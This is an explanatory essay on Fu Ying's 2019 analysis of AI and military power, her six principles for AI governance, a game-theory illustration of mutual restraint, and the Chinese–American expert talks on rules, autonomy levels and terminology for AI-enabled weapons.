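# Fu Ying's 2019 principles of restraint for AI weapons and international security

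## The 2019 essay and how it expects AI to change military power

In April 2019 Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, published an essay on how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect relations between states. She argued that a lead in AI could quickly become military superiority, though the size and form of the effect remained very uncertain. She also presented six broad principles for governing AI. That October her research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, began a joint project on rules for weapons that use AI.

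Fu came to the subject from diplomacy. She served as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, and chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, according to the author's note in her later essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. She is the founding chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which focused early on relations with the United States. In December 2018 it gathered some forty Chinese scholars and company representatives outside Beijing to discuss those relations. According to the centre's first bulletin, *变化中的世界与中美关系* (2019), the participants saw both countries paying more attention to competition and cooperation in high technology. In July 2019 Fu moderated a session on AI governance at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. CISS reported that its AI project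 team released a study there of how young Chinese people see the technology's risks.

The project with Brookings is a track-two dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between experts and former officials that do not bind their governments. The essay is not binding either; its arguments are Fu's own, and the Chinese government has its own statements on military AI. But Fu was vice-chair of the legislature's foreign affairs committee when she gave a keynote speech at China's largest international relations conference in July 2018. CNAS (2019), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, treated the speech as one of several signs that Chinese officials had begun to express concern publicly about an AI arms race and to call for new norms, perhaps even arms control.

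### One line of work under several titles

The Chinese original, 人工智能对国际关系的影响初析, appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of International Politics*. Brian Tse and Jeffrey Ding translated it as "A Preliminary Analysis of the Impact of AI on International Relations". In the reading list *Artificial Intelligence and China*, Ding, Fischer and colleagues (2020) call this translation informal and include the essay among four readings on AI and international security. CISS also published Fu's analysis as report No. 1 of 2019 in its own series. It published an English version on 20 February 2020, also as Issue 1, under a third title, *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020). The centre's first bulletin has a longer Chinese name for the centre than the one it uses now, and some English references reverse "security" and "strategy" in the name.

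The fullest early account of the argument in English comes from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019). The association, a Beijing non-governmental organisation, wrote the paper for a workshop in New York whose summary and discussion papers appear in the United Nations' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The paper draws on both the journal article and the CISS report and treats them as one argument. It quotes Fu's opening limit on her subject from the article, then the next step of the same thought from page 3 of the report. It takes her claim about battlefield advantage from page 8 of the report and her warning about uncertainty from the article. The two titles therefore belong to one line of work, but their wording may differ, so anyone who quotes Fu exactly should say which version they used.

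### Why Fu kept to the AI of 2019

Fu suggests leaving possible future AI aside. Her discussion, as the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association quotes it, is "limited to the AI technologies and relevant applications that we know of". She means systems that use deep learning and combine computing power (the hardware that does the arithmetic), algorithms (the procedures for learning) and data (the examples). In deep learning, a program adjusts a many-layered network of simple calculations until it can pick out patterns in a large body of examples.

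The future AI in question is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could reason, plan and learn across many kinds of task as a person can, and superintelligence, which would far surpass people. Both looked remote to Fu's circle in 2019. CISS's companion report, *Uncertainties* (2020), starts from the view that AI was still "weak", able to do only a specific task. Fu took the same view at a Beijing forum in November 2019, where she spoke beside Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. She said that super-intelligent AI was still far off, but that AI had already passed people in some fields under particular conditions, and that the range of those fields was growing fast. The Chinese text of her remarks is Fu (2020), *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*; an edited English text is Fu (2019), *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*.

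This narrower focus is practical because governments can compare computing power, data and skilled researchers, at least roughly, and the large powers were already competing for them. Governments can't make such a comparison for a machine that does not exist. But the analysis includes little about the systems that might matter most if they arrived early.

### From a technical lead to a battlefield advantage

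Fu's central military claim is that a state's technological superiority in AI will quickly become an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield. Most of the explanation below of how this would happen comes from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which included her claim in its own survey of military AI.

The first step in the argument is that AI is dual-use, meaning that much the same technology serves civilian and military ends. A country that leads in commercial image recognition already has much of what it needs to find vehicles in drone video. By contrast, a country that leads in shipbuilding needs years and large amounts of steel to turn that lead into a fleet. This difference helps explain the word "quickly" in Fu's claim.

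AI can bring this advantage to the armed forces by making existing weapons work better and by helping commanders make decisions, or making some itself. An AI-enabled weapon is any weapon that uses AI for some function, such as navigation, target recognition or choosing when to fire. The association counts lower cost, better survival under fire and the ability to fight in all weathers among the benefits of such weapons. Cheap machines can also attack in swarms, from many directions at once, and may wear down a defence that could have beaten each one on its own. For commanders, software can sort battlefield information, trace the source of a cyber intrusion or run a war plan through simulated games to find its weak points.

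The association stresses speed more than any other benefit. It cites a simulated air battle in 2016 in which Alpha, a program from the University of Cincinnati, controlled an F-15 and beat a human pilot flying an F-22. The association says Alpha won because it could react 250 times faster than the human brain. The result is good evidence that software can win a contest of reactions, but much weaker evidence for an "overwhelming advantage" in war, because a simulator can leave out jammed sensors, worn parts and attacks on the software itself.

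If one side's weapons react faster than people can, the other side has a motive to take people out of its own decision loop too. AI-enabled weapons then start to become autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The association expects fighting between such systems to become commonplace as sensors and algorithms improve, and thinks there may be no other way to fight in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. It foresees "flash wars", in which hypersonic missiles and swarms leave time only for machines to respond.

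That prospect makes it harder to maintain human control, which requires that people keep enough understanding, time and authority to decide on the use of force and to stop it. A person who has the authority to stop an attack but only two seconds to do so lacks effective control. The association says the biggest challenge in combining people and machines is ensuring that people can take over at any moment.

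Military use of AI in 2019 was much more limited. Systems such as the American Aegis and the Israeli Iron Dome could already identify and strike targets, but the association judged their intelligence to be low and wrote that engaging without human input was usually a last resort. Soldiers still made the final decisions. A state that led in AI research could therefore wait some time to benefit militarily, while its forces learned to trust the new systems and rebuilt their tactics around them.

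The leader also might not keep its lead. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, argued in 2018 that the fixation on the United States and China could hide a more important trend, in which AI lifts smaller and emerging powers to the front of military innovation. Ding and colleagues highlight this point in their reading list. If he is right, the cheap hardware and easily copied software that turn a technical lead into military power so quickly also make that lead shorter. Fu's claim is least convincing for small drones and most convincing for advantages that depend on something scarce, such as large amounts of computing power or data from real operations.

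In a later essay discussing *The Age of AI* by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, Fu takes up their concern about a different danger, that military AI could work in ways people cannot follow. Rivals would then find it harder to read each other's intentions, and the risk of miscalculation and escalation would rise. A clash escalates when it becomes larger or more violent, even if nobody intended it to. Unlike in a flash war, commanders may have plenty of time and still not understand what is happening.

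### Uncertainty and "a new Maginot line"

Fu claimed that a lead in AI could decide battles, but she cautioned that there was "still a great deal of uncertainty" about the extent and forms of AI's effect on military affairs. According to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, she also complained that strategy experts still tended to look at operations from a single perspective.

How much AI will change military power and what form the change will take are separate unknowns. Predictive maintenance software, one application in the association's survey, estimates which part of a machine will fail next so that mechanics can replace it in time. Although it isn't a weapon, it can in effect enlarge an air force by keeping more aircraft fit to fly. A drone swarm, another application in the survey, is far more conspicuous, but a good jammer might defeat it. An analyst has to study both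 weapons and efficiency to avoid overlooking the software or misjudging the swarm. A successful test of either technology doesn't show how much it would matter across a whole war against an opponent who adapts.

Fu argues that without a view of the whole, the responses experts propose could become "a new Maginot line", expensive and useless. The original was a chain of forts that France built along its border with Germany in the 1930s. The forts were strong, but in 1940 the main German attack went around them, through the Low Countries and the Ardennes. A state today might make a similar mistake by spending heavily on shooting down drones while its rival uses AI to disrupt its communications. The warning can also apply to rules, since a ban on one type of robot would do little about software that recommends targets to a human officer.

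This part of the argument is in tension with the claim about overwhelming advantage. A general who believes that a lead in AI converts quickly into victory has every reason to hurry, while uncertainty about what form the advantage will take is a reason to study first and invest in several applications. Fu can hold both views without contradiction, because it is possible to know that a technology will matter greatly without knowing how. But uncertainty does not reduce the fear of falling behind and may well increase it, since a government that cannot tell which application will prove decisive may pursue them all. Her advice to seek a complete picture before responding is sound for a state that expects to have time, but harder to follow for one that believes its rival is already ahead.

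### The balance between states and the norms they follow

The military argument is part of a larger claim about international order. According to CISS's summary of the English version, AI will affect that order by influencing "the international configuration and norms". Configuration here means which states have power, how much they have, and over whom. Norms are the rules and expectations states follow in dealing with one another, whether or not a treaty contains them.

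AI can shift the distribution of power through the economy as well as through the armed forces. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association expected it to raise productivity worldwide, but also to widen the gap between developed and developing countries, reshape supply chains and change the structure of employment. In 2017 and 2018, countries including China, France, India, Japan and the United Kingdom released strategies for developing AI, and Fu foresaw an "algorithm race" among the leading powers. Economic and military gains reinforce each other, since a richer economy can pay for more computing power and researchers, which the armed forces can also use.

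AI affects norms less directly, and the law of war is the clearest example. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets, never on civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both rules were written for people to apply. Distinction requires someone to tell a fighter from a farmer who carries a rifle, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender. Proportionality requires someone to judge what a military gain is worth in civilian lives, which no sensor measures.

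In 2019 the association was still asking whether these principles would apply to AI weapons and whether such weapons needed their own rules. It also asked whether the manufacturer or the user should be responsible for unlawful damage, and whether anyone should ask a commander to activate a machine because it responds faster than a human. This last question connects the norms to the balance of power, because if speed wins battles, states have a reason to accept weaker human control than they would otherwise choose. States also tend to accept what armies do regularly. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, whom the association quotes, expected that "norms will likely follow technology, with law materializing still later." On that view, the states that field AI weapons first will have a large say in the rules for everyone else.

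### The premise in 2026

Fu's decision to set future AI aside has become outdated faster than the rest of the analysis. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, published in September 2026, Xiao (2026), the deputy director of Fu's centre, described astonishingly fast progress and a growing number of accidents with the most advanced systems. Xiao also noted that the heads of leading laboratories in both the United States and China now speak openly about preparing for AGI. In 2019, the standard examples of AI were single-task programs for recognising speech or images. By contrast, Jang (2026) recounts in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* how the American government and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over military use of Claude, a general-purpose language model, because the company refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

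Such models still fit Fu's description of known AI because they use deep learning and combine computing power, algorithms and data. More computing power and data, along with better methods, produced the broad abilities that she had left for later. This strengthens her point about uncertainty, because a military plan that assumed single-purpose software would have become outdated, like the Maginot line on a smaller scale. Because these models count as known AI, a framework for known AI has to cover systems that can plan and write code as well as recognise a target.

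Chinese discussion has moved in the same direction. Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, discusses AGI, which Fu had excluded. Fu no longer excludes it either. According to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, she said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that China was paying close attention to international discussion of AGI risks, and that its scientists broadly agreed with their foreign colleagues on AI safety.

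## The six principles and the case for restraint

The six principles Fu presents are well-being, security, sharing, peace, rule of law and cooperation. CISS proposed them for AI in general, and only security, peace and rule of law bear directly on weapons. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association lists all six without defining them. The approximate definitions below follow ordinary diplomatic usage, which may be looser or stricter than Fu's own wording.

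Well-being means that states develop AI to benefit people in general and keep it within accepted ethical limits. Sharing means that rich countries help poorer ones obtain the technology and profit from it. Cooperation means exchanging research, people and technical standards across borders. Beijing had already expressed these ideas. In a message to an AI conference in September 2018, which the association quotes at length, President Xi Jinping offered to work with other countries to "promote development, protect security, and share the benefits". The principles of peace and rule of law go beyond Xi's formula.

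### Security, peace and rule of law

The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), a Stanford translation of another Chinese list, uses "secure/safe". Both meanings matter for weapons. A drone is unsafe if it mistakes a bus for a tank, and insecure if an enemy can hack it and take control. At the World Peace Forum in July 2019, according to CISS, the Tsinghua computer scientist Zhang Bo similarly separated the dangers of immature technology from those of its double-edged nature. A state that took the security principle seriously would test its AI-enabled weapons rigorously before fielding them and make sure that people could stop them. Rivals should find this the easiest principle to accept, because no army wants a weapon that fires on its own troops, whatever the other side does.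 But a state may be tempted to cut testing short when a rival seems to be ahead.

The principle of peace can require much more of states, depending on how it is read. If it only means that states should not use AI for aggression, every government can agree, since every government calls its own weapons defensive. If it means that states should choose to limit which AI weapons they build or how they use them, alone or by agreement, it requires restraint. But less military AI does not always mean more peace. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the same forum that AI could help stability by improving early warning and reconnaissance, but could also improve missile systems, encourage arms races and widen the gap between strong and weak forces.

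The rule of law between states starts with the UN Charter, which forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The law of war, which includes the rules of distinction and proportionality, governs how armies fight. AI raises difficulties under both. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association asks how anyone can tell that an attack is imminent, because a state may want software to make that judgement and strike first. It also asks whether a state is responsible when an AI weapon violates another country's sovereignty. For example, if a drone's navigation software takes it across a border without an officer's order, the neighbouring state will want to know whether that was an accident or an incursion.

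The law can't replace the peace principle, the only one of the six that gives grounds for objecting to an arms race itself. Two states racing to build autonomous weapons may break no rule, and the law of war permits any attack that meets its conditions.

The association reports, citing page 20 of the CISS version, that Fu acknowledged the principles were still vague and abstract. She said refining them would take time and discussion with experts from other countries to find the "greatest common divisor", a Chinese idiom for the widest common ground. The association counts more than forty proposals for AI ethics guidelines by 2019, and cites the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi's finding that none of them covered more than 65 percent of the others. Zeng thought a single set of guidelines was hard to achieve and unnecessary, and preferred to coordinate the existing ones. Sun Maosong of Tsinghua's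 AI institute was more cautious, and warned at the July forum against making policies and norms too early.

Because a principle such as "peace" is vague, rivals can sign it without giving anything up, but neither can show that the other has broken it.

### The other Chinese lists of 2019

Two more Chinese lists of AI principles appeared within ten weeks of Fu's essay. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the Beijing AI Principles, which cover research and development, use, and governance. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) describes their core as beneficial AI "for humankind and nature". In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp (2019) took the official English translation as a sign that the drafters wanted foreign readers. In June an expert committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight national governance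 principles, which AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes as enacted by the central government. They are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. They overlap heavily with Fu's principles of well-being, security, sharing and cooperation, and are more detailed in places, for instance on auditing AI systems and on data monopolies. But the full text in DigiChina does not mention peace, war or weapons. It places duties mostly on developers, companies and users, and its call for international dialogue comes with "full respect for each country's principles and practices". Fu's emphasis on peace extends the discussion to armed forces and the governments that direct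 them, a subject the national list leaves out, but it does not yet set a rule for them.

### From an algorithm race to shared norms

The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association combines Fu's ideas with its own in its case for restraint. It opens with Fu's forecast that "an algorithm race between AI powers is likely to emerge in the future." States in such a race compete for better software, which outsiders can't count by satellite as they can missile silos. The association compares this race with the US-Soviet arms race.

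The association makes the following points in its own voice, without attributing them to Fu. It notes that people often compare military AI with electricity, and concludes that nobody could ban a country from using it. Washington and Moscow did reach arms-control agreements, but the association thinks an "algorithm-control agreement" is unlikely given current relations between the major powers. It sees room for looser cooperation, in which states restrain themselves, take steps to build confidence and work out guidelines from practice. It also wants the United Nations to lead the search for effective governance, and cites Secretary-General António Guterres's 2018 disarmament agenda, which called for keeping weapons and AI under human control.

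In her November 2019 speech in Beijing, Fu said that China and the United States had a greater responsibility to think about what to do, because America led in AI innovation and China had done especially well in applying the technology on a large scale. She said they first had to decide whether to coordinate or confront each other. She recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union had gone through many crises, some of which threatened to destroy humanity, before they arrived at some arrangements for self-restraint and coexistence, and she asked whether the world needed an even bigger crisis this time. In December 2020, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) called for common norms despite the deterioration in relations. John Allen, a retired American general, was Fu's counterpart in the talks with Brookings. Fu thought bad relations made an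 agreement more urgent, while the association had treated them as the reason one was unlikely.

The comparison with electricity leaves more room for rules than the association's conclusion suggests. Gregory Allen, formerly of CNAS, used it to make a different point at the July 2019 forum, according to CISS's record. Early electricity caused many accidents and fires, and people put great effort into making it safe rather than banning it. The analogy is weaker for weapons, because a country benefits from safe wiring whatever its neighbours do, but may be worse off if it limits its weapons and a neighbour does not.

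### The fear of being the only one to hold back

The table below illustrates this problem with invented numbers. Neither Fu nor the association uses such a table. Each of two states chooses to restrain itself or to build AI weapons without limits. Higher numbers are better for the state that receives them.

| Illustration | State B restrains | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
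| State A builds | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both states do best if both hold back, because they save money and avoid the danger of a war at machine speed. If A is sure B will hold back, A should do the same, since its payoff is 4 rather than the 3 it would get by building. If A is sure B will build, A should build too, since its payoff is 2 rather than the 0 it would get by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, while any one hunter can slip away to catch a hare.

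We can also calculate how much trust restraint requires. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. If each state thinks the other has an even chance of building, both will build and get 2 each, instead of the 4 each would get if both restrained themselves.

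Dialogue changes *p*, A's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back, but not the payoffs. If talks raise *p* from one half to four fifths, restraint becomes the better choice, with an expected payoff of 3.2 against 2.8 for building. But a state that plans to build also does better if its rival holds back (it gets 3 instead of 2), so it too has a reason to promise restraint. A promise that a state can make without giving anything up is therefore weak evidence that it will hold back.

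Inspection changes the payoffs in the two cells where one state builds alone. If inspectors discover the programme early enough for the other state to respond, the restrained state might get 1 instead of 0, and the builder 2 instead of 3. With those numbers, A need only think B is more than one third likely to hold back for restraint to be its better choice.

Clear definitions determine which outcome the two states reach. Suppose A believes there is an 80 percent chance that B will keep its word, but a 25 percent chance that B, reading the agreement honestly, thinks it allows a weapon that A thinks it forbids. The chance that B shows the restraint A cares about is then 60 percent. This is below the two-thirds chance A needs to hold back, so A builds even though nobody has lied. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association asks for work on this problem, starting with how the autonomy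 of mines, drones and missiles differs.

Real AI competition has more than two players. Babic and Wong (2026) describe an increasingly multipolar AI world in which Saudi Arabia, France, Israel and India each have their own niche, and urge the United States and China to seek common ground with both friends and rivals. More players make restraint harder if it benefits a state only when all the others join. If state A thinks each of five other states is 90 percent likely to hold back, and that they decide independently, it would put the chance that all five do at about 59 percent, and could decide to build even though it trusts each one.

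### Payne's objection

Kenneth Payne wrote in the journal *Survival* in 2018 that "the idea of arms control for AI remains in its infancy". He expected the advantages of having AI weapons to be profound, and he saw persistent problems in defining the technologies and monitoring whether states comply.

The point about advantages is the most serious, because the table's payoffs rest on an unsupported assumption that mutual restraint is better than a lead. If building alone is worth 5 rather than 3, each state does better by building, regardless of what its rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt, and even complete trust would not make restraint the better choice for either state. Fu cannot easily dismiss this possibility, because she expects a lead in AI to become an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield.

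In theory, inspection could still make restraint the better choice. If inspectors catch a lone builder early with probability *d*, and being caught cuts its payoff from 5 to 2, cheating yields 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint once *d* is above one third. Payne's doubt about monitoring applies here, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous weapon may differ only by a software update, which an inspector cannot see by looking at the airframe.

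Fu's best available reply is that a lead in such weapons is worth less than it seems. One version is that AI will not matter so much. Tom Stefanick of Brookings told the July 2019 forum that AI was unlikely to change most military systems in the foreseeable future, and that with continued cooperation on basic research it would not open a huge gap in strength. That forecast is harder to rely on now that general-purpose models have advanced so far, and it fits badly with Fu's own claim. A stronger version is that weapons reacting faster than people can think also endanger their owner. A state that builds alone may win its battles, but it may also stumble into a war it did not want, and if that risk is large enough, its payoff falls from 5 to below 4. Fu's remark about the Cold War makes sense in these terms. The crises taught both governments how bad the outcomes could be, and she asked whether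 governments could learn this about AI without going through a crisis first.

Fu can also answer that states don't have to solve verification before they act. CNAS (2021) proposed confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps states take alone or together to build trust and prevent accidental war, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. According to CISS (2022), Fu encouraged the Chinese and American experts in April 2022 to work further on such measures and on common terms, which would help with Payne's problem of definitions. The experts had held 14 rounds of talks by August 2026, and CISS reports that the two countries' presidents agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI.

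Such measures work best where both sides want to avoid the same accident. If a state announces a drone swarm test, its neighbour is less likely to mistake the test for an attack. But the neighbour learns nothing from the announcement about a swarm the state has hidden. Payne's objection is therefore hard to answer for a ban on possessing AI weapons, but much easier for rules on how states test them, warn each other about them and use them where others can see.

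## Rules for AI weapons from the talks between Chinese and American experts

The talks between CISS and Brookings narrowed the general case for restraint to questions about what an AI-enabled weapon may attack, who must approve the strike, and what data may train the software. After the AI session at the World Peace Forum in July 2019, people from Brookings asked Fu whether experts from the two countries could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian of CISS recalled this request in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* (2025).

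Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks for Brookings, said at the same event that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race while the two governments hardly communicated about it. He wanted to begin with two countries because he thought norms against nuclear proliferation had developed first between the superpowers and then spread.

### Three meetings and four subjects

The experts met in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and in Munich on 14 February 2020, during the city's annual security conference. Because of the pandemic, they held their third meeting online, on 26 and 27 October 2020, according to CISS (2020). Fu and John Allen, then president of Brookings, led the two sides. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in California, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest, supported the project.

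Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, headed the Chinese research team. *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (Huang, 2020) lists the team's other members, including the secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a specialist in human-computer interaction, and two engineers from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company.

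Both sides kept the discussions confidential until December 2020. Meserole thought the most useful early papers were memos in which each team described how it thought AI systems fail. If officers believe that a rival doesn't understand these failures, they expect it to rush weapons into service and have a reason to do the same. The memos weakened that reason, but an army may still use a weapon before anyone fixes the faults that experts know about.

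In their paired essays of December 2020, Fu and Allen described the four subjects of the talks: off-limits targets, proportionality, human oversight and norm-building. On off-limits targets, the teams asked whether AI-enabled weapons need limits that other weapons do not have, including regions where nobody may use them. Fu later gave nuclear power plants and large dams as examples of places to protect. On proportionality and human oversight, the teams asked how to keep a machine's use of force within bounds and avoid unintended escalation. Norm-building covered the role the two countries should play in making international rules.

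The remaining subject, off-limits data, covers both what data an army may use to train its weapons and what it may do to an enemy's data. An attacker could corrupt a system's training data so that it mistakes a civilian target for a military one, and the teams discussed whether states should agree not to do this. CISS (2020) reported that at a forum on 18 December 2020, Chinese experts proposed a "traffic light" rule for data collection, which would bar attacks on civilian targets and allow them only on fully identified military ones. The published summary has no rule for ambiguous cases, such as a lorry that carries food on one trip and ammunition on the next.

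### How a technical fault could widen a war

Fu's first worry in the 2020 essay is that attackers may be unable to limit the scope of their strikes. She doubted that existing AI could reliably distinguish military from civilian targets and keep indirect damage within limits. If a swarm sent against one radar also hit a power station, the defender would see an attack on its cities and, unable to know that the software had failed, respond with a similar attack.

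Flawed training data can cause trouble before anyone fires. Nobody can yet keep every bias out of an AI system's training data, and another country might contaminate it. If a reconnaissance system then reports missile launchers that are not there, commanders may move their own forces in response, and the other side's satellites will detect a real deployment.

Fu called cooperation between people and machines the ultimate challenge. Software lacks common sense and cannot fully explain its advice, and in her view no current approach to AI reproduces human intuition, emotion or sense of responsibility. In a crisis, an officer who can't see why a program recommends a strike must either trust it blindly or take time to check it, and there may not be enough time. This is her most lasting concern, because better data and more accurate sensors would not remove it.

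Fu Ying wanted states to limit the damage that AI-enabled weapons can do, check the quality of training data and respect the initiative of human commanders. An army could start on all three now. She also wanted states to prohibit decision aids "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, that would ban every decision aid in service, since no software bears responsibility for anything.

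### A ban or existing law

Some experts want to ban weapons that identify and kill people on their own, arguing that no machine should have power over human life. Fu replied that consensus on a total ban on AI weapons would be hard to reach, that any negotiations would drag on, and that militarisation was "all but inevitable" at the current rate of development. She thought it more practical to make AI-enabled weapons comply with existing international law and to have states work together to prevent accidents.

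Her reply addresses a broader proposal than the one she describes. A ban on machines that choose to kill people would still allow AI for navigation, maintenance, missile defence and much target recognition. The militarisation of AI may well be inevitable, but that does not make this kind of weapon inevitable.

Another argument for a ban is practical. In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, the CISS researcher Zhu Rongsheng (2021) cites the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, who argues that autonomous weapons cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones or judge what people intend. Such a weapon might kill a civilian who picks up a rifle without intending to attack anyone. The United States has told other governments that autonomous weapons could strike more precisely and so harm fewer civilians. But greater precision only helps a weapon hit the target it has chosen, and Sharkey's objection is that it may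 choose the wrong one.

Allen also wrote in his essay that armed forces will be less willing to give up AI systems once they have paid for them and built their plans around them. Supporters of a ban could argue from this that waiting for a consensus makes it harder to reach, though Allen did not draw that conclusion.

Events so far support Fu's view on feasibility. In *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that some people advocated a ban while others wanted to borrow from earlier arms control or regulate how the technology develops, and expected no approach to prevail soon. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that in 2026 Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, still thought a major global convention was unlikely in the short term. One reason is that monitoring is difficult, a problem Payne raised. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official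 who led the American delegation in later rounds of the talks, also stresses this problem in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

Existing law also restricts AI weapons more than it appears to. Fu wrote that AI-enabled platforms can hardly tell which attacks are necessary, appropriate and balanced. If she is right, an army that leaves these judgements to the platform is likely to break existing law. Her approach is weak because each army reviews its own weapons and decides whether they comply, whereas a ban would set the same limit for every army in advance.

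### What the two teams affirmed

According to Allen, both teams affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly distinction and proportionality, and that developers and operators should have training and bear responsibility for compliance. They also affirmed that the weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and that the talks should continue. The experts also agreed on the need for more testing and for AI that is easier to explain.

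Fu adds that both sides agreed on the need for restraint in the military field. Allen does not list this among the three affirmations, and neither essay names a weapon that either country should give up. The two sides also described human control differently. CISS's account of the October 2020 meeting refers to human supervision "throughout the process of autonomous decision-making", while Allen described the control as "appropriate". A weapon that loses radio contact on its way to a target does not meet the Chinese wording but may meet the American one.

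Several of the more specific ideas came from the Chinese side alone. Li Bin wanted engineers to build the basic norms of international law into the design of weapons. Chinese experts in particular pressed for states to accept legal responsibility for military actions involving AI, and they proposed the data rule and a scale of weapon autonomy. Fu suggested an international committee of researchers, officials and policy specialists, modeled on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Allen's essay raises limits on targets and data as questions, without proposing an American answer.

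### Five levels of autonomy, applied to one drone

The Chinese scale has five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Fu offered it as an example of how states might grade weapons and secure the role of people, but she did not define the levels. The last four names match the upper levels of a well-known scale for self-driving cars. On that scale, a "conditionally" automated car drives itself but hands control to a person in situations it cannot handle.

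The names of the levels leave much undefined. Suppose an army sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target, to destroy a mobile air-defence radar near a village. The table gives one possible reading of each level for this attack.

| Level | What the munition does | What the human still decides | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated | Flies and circles by itself | Finds the radar on video, aims and orders the dive | Whether an autopilot alone brings a weapon onto the scale |
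| Partially automated | Also marks objects that look like radars | Accepts or rejects each mark and orders the dive | How much time and information the operator must have |
| Conditionally automated | Attacks radars within a set area and period, and calls the operator if something does not fit | Sets the conditions before launch and answers calls | What the munition does if nobody answers |
| Highly automated | Searches, chooses and attacks throughout the mission | Chooses the mission and may call off an attack | Whether the power to stop it must survive jamming |
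| Fully automated | Does all this without human intervention | At most, whether to launch | How far and how long it may hunt, and whether software may launch it |

On this reading, the largest step is from partial to conditional automation, because a person then approves a type of strike in advance instead of each strike on a specific target. If a school bus stops beside a targeted radar ten minutes after launch, the operator of a partially automated munition can see it and wait. A conditionally automated munition will hold off only if someone made the absence of civilians a condition for striking and the software can recognise a bus.

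A single grade can also obscure how autonomous a weapon is in the functions that matter most. A munition might navigate with full automation but need a person to identify every target. In CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), Chinese experts divide an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action. They argue that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern if it plays no part in the killing. A more useful scale would grade each step separately, starting with the choice of target.

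### Two glossaries for the same weapons

Definitions soon took up much of the work. CISS reported that at the fifth round, on 30 October 2021, the experts compared key terms and then worked through five imaginary cases of escalation involving AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-gaming specialist at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At later in-person meetings, Chinese and American experts played on the same teams. This let them discuss a mistake that neither government would want, without first arguing over who had made it.

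By the end of 2021, the Chinese and American experts had reviewed how academics in their two countries defined the core terms. Zhu reported little disagreement except for clear differences over a few terms. The teams then chose to compare their vocabularies instead of merging them. In February 2024 they discussed six terms, including autonomous weapons systems, and set out the definitions that each government's agencies had published, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Each side published its own glossary that year. A year later they exchanged twenty terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

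The differences affect how the drone over the village is classified. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts use the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that an operator can override. The munition therefore counts as autonomous from the conditional level upwards. The Chinese glossary repeats the Chinese government's test for an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, which must be lethal, act without human control for the entire mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond human prediction. Even a fully automated munition falls outside that category if it targets only radars and cannot learn.

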